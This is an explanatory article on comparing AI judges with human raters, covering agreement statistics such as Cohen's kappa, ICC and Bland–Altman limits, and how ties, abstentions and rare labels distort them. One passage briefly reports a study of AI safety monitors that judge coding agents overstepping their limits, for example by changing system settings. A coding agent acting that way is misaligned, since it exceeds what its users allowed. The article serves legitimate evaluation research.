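# Measuring the gap between AI and human judgments of the same items

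## What does it mean to compare an AI's judgment with a person's?

Researchers who build or study AI systems regularly need judgments about text, such as whether an answer is helpful, how well a summary covers an article, or which of two replies does less harm. People used to make most of these judgments. Since about 2023, researchers have often given the work to a large language model, a system that learns to read and write from large amounts of text. To find out whether the model's judgments can replace human ones, they have the model and some people judge the same material, then measure how much their judgments differ. Researchers also make this comparison in essay marking, peer review, law and ethics.

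An item is whatever is being judged, such as an answer, a pair of answers, an essay or a moral case. An AI judge is an AI system that gives a verdict, score or preference on an item, and a human rater is a person who answers the same question about the same item. The gap is any measured difference between their judgments, and it means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### One item, four judgments

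*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an item in which a user asks for four headlines about a discovery in renewable bio-energy. The headlines should be catchy and scientifically accurate, and handle the ethical dilemmas with care. Answer A offers long headlines, most of which mention ethics. Answer B offers short ones, such as "Breakthrough in Renewable Bio-Energy". A human rater had voted differently from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which preferred A because none of B's headlines touched on the ethical dilemmas.

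Suppose that three people and an AI judge also score both answers from 1 to 5, with these hypothetical results:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Prefers | Certainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 3 | 2 | A | picks A in ten runs out of ten | B ignores the ethics |
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | A | sure | B ignores the ethics |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 3 | A | nearly calls it a tie | A sounds more scientific |
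| Rater 3 | 3 | 4 | B | sure | B is catchier |

The AI judge and Rater 1 put the answers in the same order for the same reason, but the AI judge scores each answer two points lower. Rater 2 prefers the same answer as the AI judge, but with much less certainty and for reasons the AI judge never mentions. Rater 3 reverses the order but is the only person who gives answer A the same score as the AI judge. Rater 3 is therefore the AI judge's closest match if we count identical scores, but the most distant if we compare orderings. Statisticians distinguish association, which is how far two raters' scores rise and fall together regardless of their absolute level, from agreement, which is how far the raters give the same scores.

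Most studies compare the AI judge with a pooled label rather than with each person separately. The label combines the human ratings of an item, usually by majority, median or mean, and the choice of method can change the result. Here the majority vote and the mean score (4.0 against 3.7) favour A, but the median score is 4 for both answers. All three methods discard Rater 2's hesitation.

Real data show the same split between level and order. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students and three AI judges rated legal analyses of free-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had written under three different prompts. For comprehensiveness, the students' average scores for the three prompts were 3.95, 4.45 and 4.22 out of 5, and the AI judges' were 3.61, 4.13 and 4.00. Both groups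 ranked the prompts in the same order, though the AI judges gave slightly lower scores for all three. They agreed much less about which individual analyses were good. Case by case, each AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

Reliability is how far a rater, or a panel of raters, would give the same ratings on a second occasion. Health researchers often express it as a ratio, which Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, adopt as their working definition:

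reliability = variance between items ÷ total variance of all the ratings

Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) point out in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* that the same amount of rating error lowers reliability more when the items resemble one another. The law students' ratings show a related problem. Their comprehensiveness scores were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all the scores were high, and their chance-corrected agreement (agreement beyond what the overall frequency of each score would produce by luck) was only 0.09.

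Validity is how far a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. A judge that always rewards length may be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Raina and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their AI judges, which agreed with one another much better (0.41) than the students did but tracked the students' judgments only weakly. Their suspicion is reasonable, but when scores bunch at the top of the scale, any judge has little variation to track, which could also weaken the match.

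### The forms a judgment takes

Raters can express the same opinion in several forms. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which examines how 24 recent papers report their results, advises naming the form before any statistic. The simplest form is pass or fail on a single criterion. An ordinal score, such as 1 to 5, also shows degree. Some studies collect both. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether AI answers respect human rights, asks its AI judges to label each answer "aligned" or "misaligned" and to rate it from 1 to 9, where 1 is best.

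A continuous score can take any value in a range. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, obtained one from an ordinary 1-to-5 question by averaging the five digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A model that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 receives a score of 4.4, which a person who has to circle one number cannot give.

In a preference judgment, the rater says which of two answers is better, with or without the option of a tie. Counting ties can greatly change the measured agreement. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers in pairs and, separately, grade single answers from 1 to 10, then converted the grades into preferences. GPT-4's two sets of first-turn verdicts matched 97% of the time when cases with a tie in either set were excluded, and 70% of the time when they were included.

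Some judges may also abstain, usually with a verdict such as "cannot assess". Suppose an AI judge rules on 80 of 100 items and matches the human label on 72 of them. Of the 20 items it declines, the human rater passed 12 and failed 8. If the researcher drops the abstentions, agreement is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Counting abstentions as fails adds 8 matches and gives 80% across all 100 items, while treating them as a separate verdict gives 72%. Rao and Callison-Burch found that papers almost never present their handling of abstentions as a deliberate choice. Human raters can abstain too. Zheng and colleagues let them skip up to five questions when they lacked confidence, which may have tilted the human votes towards easier items.

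### Conditions for a fair comparison

A gap between AI and human judgments reflects the judges only if everything else is the same, including the items they judge. In the study by Raina and colleagues, law students rated 30 pairs of analyses while the AI judges rated every possible pair, so some of the difference in average ratings could come from the extra pairs.

The AI and the human raters should also get the same question and the same rubric (the written criteria for each score). SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries that Fabbri and colleagues released in 2021, is now a standard benchmark for AI judges. Its raters saw five summaries at once and scored fluency from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as well-written, grammatical sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested AI judges against those scores. One used a three-point scale and its own definition,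 another told the model that one star meant "disfluency", a term for disturbed speech, and the third gave no definition. Any gap in such a test combines differences between the judges with differences between the questions they were asked. An easy remedy is to give raters the exact prompt that the model receives, as *Tiny Moves* (2026) did.

Both sides also need the same information. In *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning in language models, human annotators and AI judges all saw the country, the documented social norm, the situation, the question and the response, and chose among the same three labels. This condition is becoming harder to meet. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that run code, open files or look up sources before they decide. A person who sees only the text of an answer has less evidence than these judges,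 and that difference alone may explain a disagreement.

Human raters should give their verdicts before they see the AI's, because seeing it first can bring theirs closer to it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided its labels. GPT-4's labels were compared with these using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that GPT-4 also chose. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who worked unaided, and the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' overlap with a model's labels rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when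 they saw its suggestions.

These results matter for interpreting studies like *NormGym* (2026), which showed raters the AI judge's score and rationale for each example. *NormGym* reports that people generally agreed with the judge, but this shows only that they found its verdicts acceptable, not that they would have reached the same verdicts on their own. Raters also influence each other. SummEval's experts scored the summaries twice, and when they could see their colleagues' first scores in the second round, their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71.

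Finally, researchers have to specify which people they mean by "human". Narayanan compared one AI judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries. Averaged over four qualities, the judge's scores correlated 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The claim that this judge "agrees with humans" is therefore true only of the expert panel. The crowd workers were not answering at random, since each of them predicted the rest of their panel well (about 0.62), and the experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the AI judge did. Both panels were reliable, so a reliability check would not have flagged a problem. The experts' scores depended partly on which system had written a summary, while the crowd's depended on the source article and hardly at all on the system. These results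 don't settle which panel was right, and the panels differed in procedure as well as in expertise.

### Why researchers make the comparison

The most common reason to compare AI and human judgments is that human raters are expensive and slow. Zheng and colleagues paid theirs about $35 an hour, and a developer who wants to test every new version of a model cannot wait for people to read thousands of answers each time. If an AI judge gives much the same verdicts as people, the developer can use it for most of the answers.

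A second reason to compare AI and human judgments is the growing use of AI judges inside other systems. According to You and colleagues, AI verdicts now help to rank models, select training data and supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce whatever scores well. The model can therefore pick up the judge's faults. For this reason, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared several candidate judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority 75.3% of the time and Claude-4-Sonnet 50.0%. Safety tests need the same check. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looks for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the AI judge agreed with people on 86.7% of labels about rule violations, while people agreed with each other on 88.9%.

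Other researchers care about the AI's verdicts for their own sake. When *UDHRBench* asks a model whether an answer respects human rights, a gap between the model's verdicts and the raters' may show where their standards differ. In this kind of research, a difference in reasons can matter as much as a difference in verdicts.

### The 80% result

Before language models could judge answers, developers who wanted cheap scores used formulas that counted the words an answer shared with a reference text. These formulas work poorly for open-ended writing. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an alternative. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. Because GPT-4's verdict sometimes changed when the answers swapped places, they ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if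 the verdicts conflicted. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong AI judge matches human preferences about as well as people match one another.

This became the usual argument for AI judges, and papers such as *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) still cite the study for it. The figures are sound but support a narrower claim. They exclude ties, which removes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Agreement also depended on the items, rising from 70% when the two competing models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better.

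GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, compared with 81% between people, doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than a person. The paper explains that a judge can beat the human figure just by siding with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

Later work questions how to interpret such percentages. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that percent agreement barely separated good AI judges from poor ones, even on tasks where people largely agreed. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats an AI judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people. Chehbouni and colleagues question the use of human ratings as the standard, since a high correlation with them is reassuring only if they measure the right thing.

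### Predicting people and judging correctly

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "agreement" for two different aims: predicting what people would say and judging correctly. The two are nearly the same for the bio-energy headlines, because a headline's quality depends largely on whether readers find it catchy. They differ when an item has a right answer that people can miss.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from 350 pairs of responses to hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect response, and the correct answer comes from the source dataset rather than from a vote. They argue that crowd workers under time pressure cannot check a difficult proof or program, and may prefer the response that is longer or sounds more plausible. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with those workers would make the same mistakes.

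What counts as a fault also depends on the aim. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that a discrepancy may come from a bias in the AI, from a bias in people, or from a difference that is neither good nor bad. Suppose people and an AI judge both favour long answers. A researcher who wants correct verdicts should remove that preference from the AI judge. But if the researcher wants to forecast human votes, removing it would widen the gap between the AI's judgments and people's.

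In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged two answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The solutions run from −14 to 4, so there are 19. One answer was 19 and the other was 20, and GPT-4 chose 20, despite instructions to solve the problem first. If most human raters had made the same mistake, GPT-4's verdict would have counted as agreement, and a judge that chose 19 would have shown a gap.

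## Which statistic should measure the disagreement?

The same verdicts can give an agreement figure of 0.82 or 0.31, depending on the statistic a researcher picks. Suppose a human rater and an AI judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers, with these hypothetical results:

| | AI passes | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Human fails | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

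The two agree on 76 + 6 = 82 answers. This gives a raw agreement of 0.82, which papers call accuracy when they treat the human label as correct. Much of that agreement would occur anyway, because both raters pass most answers. If the AI judge handed out its 90 passes at random, both would pass 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the answers and both would fail 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, so chance agreement is 0.74. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

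kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

The result is low because the AI judge failed only 6 of the 20 answers that the human failed, as the second row of the table shows. A judge that passed every answer would have an accuracy of 0.80 and a kappa of 0. For a developer who wants to keep bad answers away from users, 6 out of 20 is the most important figure.

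Accuracy and kappa don't show whether the AI judge is stricter or more lenient than the human. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that both statistics stay the same if the two disagreement counts, 4 and 14, are swapped. After the swap, the AI judge is the stricter rater. It catches 6 of the 10 answers that the human fails and wrongly fails 14 good ones. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing all four counts, which requires no extra data collection.

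### Five names for one coefficient

Many papers also report a correlation. For two pass-or-fail raters, the usual choice is the phi coefficient:

phi = (76 × 6 − 4 × 14) ÷ √(80 × 20 × 90 × 10) = 400 ÷ 1,200 = 0.33

Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) all give 0.33 here too. Phi is Pearson's correlation for data with two values, and MCC is another name for phi. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank. The human's 20 fails share the average rank 10.5 and the 80 passes share 60.5, so ranking only shifts and stretches the original zeros and ones, which doesn't change the correlation.

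Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of answers. Both raters put the same answer ahead in 76 × 6 = 456 pairs and opposite answers ahead in 4 × 14 = 56 pairs, a difference of 400. The human gives one pass and one fail in 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs, and the AI judge does so in 90 × 10 = 900. The square root of 1,600 × 900 is 1,200, so tau-b is again 400 ÷ 1,200. All five coefficients are equal for pass-or-fail verdicts, so a paper that lists them all has one piece of evidence, not five. The coefficients differ on a scale with more than two values.

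Kappa differs from phi because the two raters have different pass rates. Chance alone would produce 8 answers that only the human passes and 18 that only the AI judge passes. The raters agree on 4 more passes than chance would produce (76 against 72) and 4 more fails (6 against 2). Kappa divides this 4 by the ordinary average of 8 and 18, which is 13. Phi divides it by their geometric mean, the square root of 8 × 18, which is 12. The ordinary average is larger unless the two counts are equal, which happens only when both raters pass the same share of answers.

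Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat the difference between kappa and phi as a measure of how far the AI's pass rate has drifted from the human's. But this difference can be small even when the drift is large. Here the AI judge fails half as many answers as the human does, yet kappa and phi differ by only 0.02. The pass rates, 80% for the human and 90% for the AI, show the drift more clearly. They also limit how high kappa can be. Even if the human had also failed all 10 answers that the AI failed, kappa would be only 0.62.

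Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected from all the raters' pooled labels. For this table it is 0.30, almost the same as kappa. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, prefer alpha because it works with any number of raters, handles missing ratings and lets the researcher decide how serious each kind of disagreement is. Those advantages matter little here, because there are only two raters and both gave every answer a pass or a fail.

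### When almost everything passes

Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. The AI judge in the example passes 95% of the answers that the human passes and catches 30% of those that the human fails. If its behaviour stays the same and only the share of bad answers changes, the figures move like this:

| Answers the human fails | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 82% | 0.31 |
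| 5% | 92% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 94% | 0.08 |

Raters can agree on most items and still have a kappa near zero, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Haldar and Hockenmaier give a simple case in which both raters use the more common of two labels 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so raters who agree on 90% of items do slightly worse than chance.

Graded scores can produce the same effect. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning extracted from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for the form of summaries, although 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and none differed by more than a point. A sample of just 14 summaries could produce these figures if one rater marked down a single summary by a point and the other marked down two different ones by a point. They would agree on 11 of 14, or 78.6%, but chance agreement would be 80.6%, so kappa would be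 −0.11. In the same study, counts of citation errors varied much more between items, and their weighted kappas were 0.85 and 0.91.

Some researchers respond by replacing kappa. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tests economic advice from language models in India, uses prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) to measure agreement between the people who checked its translations. PABAK sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, regardless of how often raters used each label. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports both PABAK and Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement falls as raters use the labels less evenly.

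These substitutes avoid alarming values, but they can also make a useless judge look good. On the 100-answer table, the AI judge has a PABAK of 0.64, while a judge that passes everything has 0.60. Their AC1 values both round to 0.76. The substitutes are reasonable for confirming that nearly all of a set of translations are acceptable, as in *RupeeBias*, but they are a poor choice when the judge is meant to find rare failures.

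The same caution applies to dismissing low kappas. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with human annotators who looked for coding agents overstepping their limits, for example by changing system settings. Several judges had kappas near or below zero on the rarest violations, and the paper attributes most of this to the paradox, after a check of the judges' reasoning. The paradox explains why the kappas are low, but the disagreements fell on the few cases that a human had flagged or the judge had flagged wrongly, which are the cases a safety monitor exists to sort out. With so few of them, an honest report would give a count, such as "caught 2 of 5", and a larger sample of violations would help more than a different coefficient.

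### Abstentions and ties

Now let the AI judge also answer "cannot assess". Suppose it does so for 15 answers that it used to pass, of which the human passed 7 and failed 8. The three treatments described earlier each answer a different question:

| Treatment | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the abstentions | How good are the verdicts that the judge does give? | 75 of 85 | 0.48 |
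| Count them as fails | How well would a system work if it held back every answer the judge didn't pass? | 83 of 100 | 0.51 |
| Keep a third verdict | Do the AI and the human use all three verdicts alike? | 75 of 100 | 0.34 |

If the researcher drops the abstentions, the result describes all 100 answers only if abstaining is unrelated to how the judge would have performed. That is not the case here, because the human failed 8 of the 15 skipped answers but only 20 of all 100. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting coverage, the share of items that received a verdict, next to any figure that excludes abstentions. If abstentions count as fails, the system stops 14 of the 20 bad answers instead of 6, but it also holds back 11 good ones instead of 4. Treating "cannot assess" as a third verdict keeps all the information, but unweighted kappa then counts "pass" against "cannot assess" as just as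 large a disagreement as "pass" against "fail". Weighted kappa can count the first as a smaller disagreement, but the researcher should state the weights.

The three results don't always fall in the same order. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, in which the human also abstains, the same three treatments give kappas of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37, so dropping abstentions gives the highest kappa.

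Ties raise a similar problem in preference judgments. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, compared eight AI judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. People declared a tie in about 40% of comparisons, and the judges did so in 13% to 47%. Agreement was 44% to 49% with ties included, and 72% to 78% when counting only comparisons in which both the person and the judge picked a winner. Excluding ties also changed how the judges ranked by kappa. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had the second-lowest kappa of the eight with ties (0.16) and the highest without them (0.55).

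A third rule counts a tie as agreement with any verdict. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used it for two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and their agreement on one set of comparisons rose from 30.5% to 86.5%. The paper presents the higher figure as allowing for uncertainty. However, a judge that always declared a tie would score 100% under this rule, so the figure is weak evidence that the two judges see the same differences.

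A tie from an AI judge can also mean different things. Zhao and colleagues separate ties between equivalent answers, ties on close calls that also divide people, and ties on pairs where people reliably see a better answer. Only the last kind is a clear failure. To find it, they built 100 pairs with a moderate difference in quality, and both human annotators preferred the same answer in 91 of them. An overall tie rate would hide an AI judge's failures on those pairs because it counts all three kinds of tie together.

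Agreement on single comparisons may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the data of Kargi and Salinas, the AI judges' kappas were only 0.15 to 0.23 with ties included, but their rankings of 55 models had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking. Each model appeared in about 900 comparisons on average, and mistakes that favour no particular model largely cancel out over that many. The distances between models were less accurate, with average errors of 28 to 63 points on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. Rank correlation is the statistic needed to find out which model is best, but anyone who acts on individual verdicts needs to know the item-level agreement.

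### Scores on a scale

With graded scores, the size of a disagreement matters too. Weighted kappa takes this into account. In its usual quadratic form, a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that this was the most common statistic in the field, followed by Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. The review warns that these correlations can be high even when agreement is low.

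An extreme case shows why. Suppose a human scores 40 answers on a scale from 0 to 5, and ten answers get a 1, ten get a 2, ten get a 3 and ten get a 4. A generous AI judge adds one point to every score. An erratic AI judge adds one point to five of the answers at each level and subtracts one point from the other five.

| Statistic | Generous judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.75 |
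| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean signed error | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bland–Altman limits | +1.0 to +1.0 | −2.0 to +2.0 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The generous judge's scores correlate perfectly with the human's but never match them. If the pass mark were 3, the judge would pass ten answers that the human fails. Mean absolute error, the average size of a miss, detects this disagreement but is the same for the erratic judge. Quadratic-weighted kappa has the same limitation, since it combines a constant shift and random scatter into one number. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) addresses this by requiring both a weighted kappa near 1 and a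 mean signed error near 0 before calling a model well aligned with human markers.

Bland–Altman limits, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman devised for comparing medical instruments, show shift and scatter separately. They are the mean difference between two raters plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits. The limits are in the units of the original scale, so a teacher can see that the erratic judge may be about two points off in either direction.

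The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the reliability ratio given earlier. The version for absolute agreement treats a constant shift as error, while the version for consistency ignores it. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) used absolute agreement to compare human markers with one another, but consistency to compare AI models with the human consensus, on the grounds that a model that marks everyone 0.3 points too low needs only a simple correction. That is fair if someone makes the correction, but otherwise every student still loses 0.3 points.

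The mean absolute error also needs adjusting when scales differ in length, because an error of one point is a fifth of a 0-to-5 scale but a tenth of a 0-to-10 scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares several scales, so it uses a normalised error that runs from 0 to 1 on all of them, along with an ICC for absolute agreement.

An AI judge can correlate well with human scores and still fail a test of agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 AI judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. It then tested agreement by comparing the kappas of those 36 with the kappas between people, and nine of them (25%) failed.

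*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more can be learned about a judge from several statistics than from one. GPT-5.4-mini and human reviewers marked the same 45 solutions to German law exams. On a 100-point scale, the model's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers', so it was neither strict nor lenient overall. The correlation was 0.76, and the kappa for passing or failing was 0.60. But the mean absolute error was 2.7 points on the German scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The tiny difference in average marks would reassure an examiner who wanted the pass rate to stay the same, but a student near the pass mark would worry about an error of 2.7 points.

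### How certain is the number?

The kappa of 0.31 in the opening example comes from 100 answers, only 20 of which the human failed. A researcher can estimate how much it might vary with the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates kappa. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms an interval, which for this table runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Another judge with a kappa of 0.40 may therefore be no better.

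The computer should draw whole items rather than single verdicts. Suppose the 100 verdicts came from 20 answers, each judged on five criteria. A judge that misreads one answer may get all five criteria wrong, so the five verdicts are not independent. If errors on the same answer had a correlation of 0.3, the 100 verdicts would carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that drawing single verdicts makes the interval too narrow in such cases. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives a bootstrap interval for each of its judges' kappas and draws no strong conclusions from small differences between them.

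When there are several criteria, the measured agreement also depends on how they are combined. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, an easy criterion applies to 80% of items and has a kappa of 0.9, while a hard one applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. Averaging the two kappas gives 0.55, but putting all the verdicts into one table gives about 0.85. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found the same kind of inflation among its human annotators, whose weighted kappa was 0.59 for all criteria together, higher than the average for the separate criteria. If everyone gives high marks for clarity and low marks for depth, combining the two makes the raters appear to agree even when they disagree about which answers are clearer or deeper.

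### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest comparison of agreement statistics for AI judges. They tested 21 models from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments, some for separate checks of consistency and position bias. They switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the conditions comparable, so the results may understate what some judges can do.

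The judges worked on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs with one correct answer each, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs with one answer marked as better.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
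| RewardBench | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, though the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. The paper's text also includes Claude Opus 4.6, but its table ranks that model fourth on RewardBench.

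Part of this instability is probably noise. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, while the standard error of each kappa is about 0.015, even treating all 2,391 comparisons as independent, which they aren't because they come from only 80 questions. The order of judges in the middle of the MT-Bench ranking therefore means little. The spread on JudgeBench, which tests correctness rather than preference, is too wide for noise to explain. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least one preference benchmark and one correctness benchmark, and their results support this.

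RewardBench also shows how the order of the answers can make kappa uninformative. Its standard files always put the better answer first, so the correct label is "A" for every pair. When one rater gives every item the same label, observed agreement equals chance agreement, and every judge gets a kappa of zero, even a perfect one. Norman and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the order of the answers.

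### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

*Reliability without Validity* claims that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. The paper calls this difference "kappa deflation" and finds a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. It attributes the gap to MT-Bench having three evenly balanced labels (A, B and tie), with chance agreement of about one third.

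Balanced labels can't explain a kappa of 0.48 when raw agreement is 0.85. If chance agreement is one third, kappa is (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 0.71. With only two labels, both raters would need to use one of them about 82% of the time to reach that. The paper says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but when two raters use the labels in the same proportions, balance minimizes it.

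The two figures probably differ because they cover different items. Norman and colleagues define raw agreement to exclude every comparison that the human called a tie, but they describe no such exclusion for kappa, which they compute against the full set of human labels. In the original MT-Bench results, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when ties count and 85% when they don't. Zheng and colleagues put random guessing at 33% and 50%, which gives kappas of about 0.49 and 0.70. The reported kappa of 0.48 is close to the value with ties, so it almost certainly includes them.

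The 37-point gap comes from two steps, and only the second involves kappa. Including ties lowers agreement from 85% to about 65%, and correcting for chance then lowers it to 0.48. Without ties, the chance correction alone would lower agreement from 0.85 to about 0.70.

JudgeBench may have a smaller version of the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a raw agreement of 0.964 there and a kappa of 0.841, but if the correct answer is "A" about half the time, that agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93. JudgeBench has no human ties to leave out, so the raw figure may also exclude cases in which the AI judge declared a tie.

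The kappas remain useful for comparing judges within a benchmark, and a value near 0.48 on MT-Bench is much less impressive than "85% agreement" sounds. But the difference between two statistics has a clear meaning only if both come from the same items and treat ties the same way. A reader can test this by calculating the chance agreement that the two published figures imply and checking whether the labels could produce it.

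The table below matches each kind of judgment with a suitable main statistic and with the figures that should appear beside it.

| Judgment | Main statistic | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Cohen's kappa | The four counts |
| Preference between two answers | Kappa with ties and without | Both raters' tie rates |
| Verdicts with "cannot assess" | Kappa under a stated treatment | Coverage |
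| Ordinal score, such as 1 to 5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Mean signed error |
| Continuous score | ICC for absolute agreement | Mean absolute error and Bland–Altman limits |
| Several raters or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha | How it weighs each disagreement |
| Ranking of whole systems | Spearman's correlation | Error in the distances between systems |

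## How closely do people agree with one another, and is the AI compared fairly with them?

A correlation of 0.30 between an AI judge and human ratings can be nearly the best possible result or a clear failure, depending on how closely the people agree with one another. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' ratings across hundreds of occupations, and those ratings are so noisy that even a flawless judge would reach only about 0.30. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. If a judge's correlation with those scores were only 0.30, noise in the human ratings could explain almost none of the shortfall.

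Researchers need to report human–human agreement alongside AI–human agreement and measure both with the same kind of comparison. Many instead compare the AI with a pooled label but compare people with one another individually, which makes high agreement easier for the AI to reach.

### How noise limits a correlation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for the effect of random error on a correlation. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, use it to compare groups of raters. For an AI judge and a set of human ratings, it becomes:

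observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the AI × reliability of the human ratings)

The true correlation is what a researcher would find if neither side made random errors. The formula assumes that the errors on the two sides are unrelated to each other and to the true scores.

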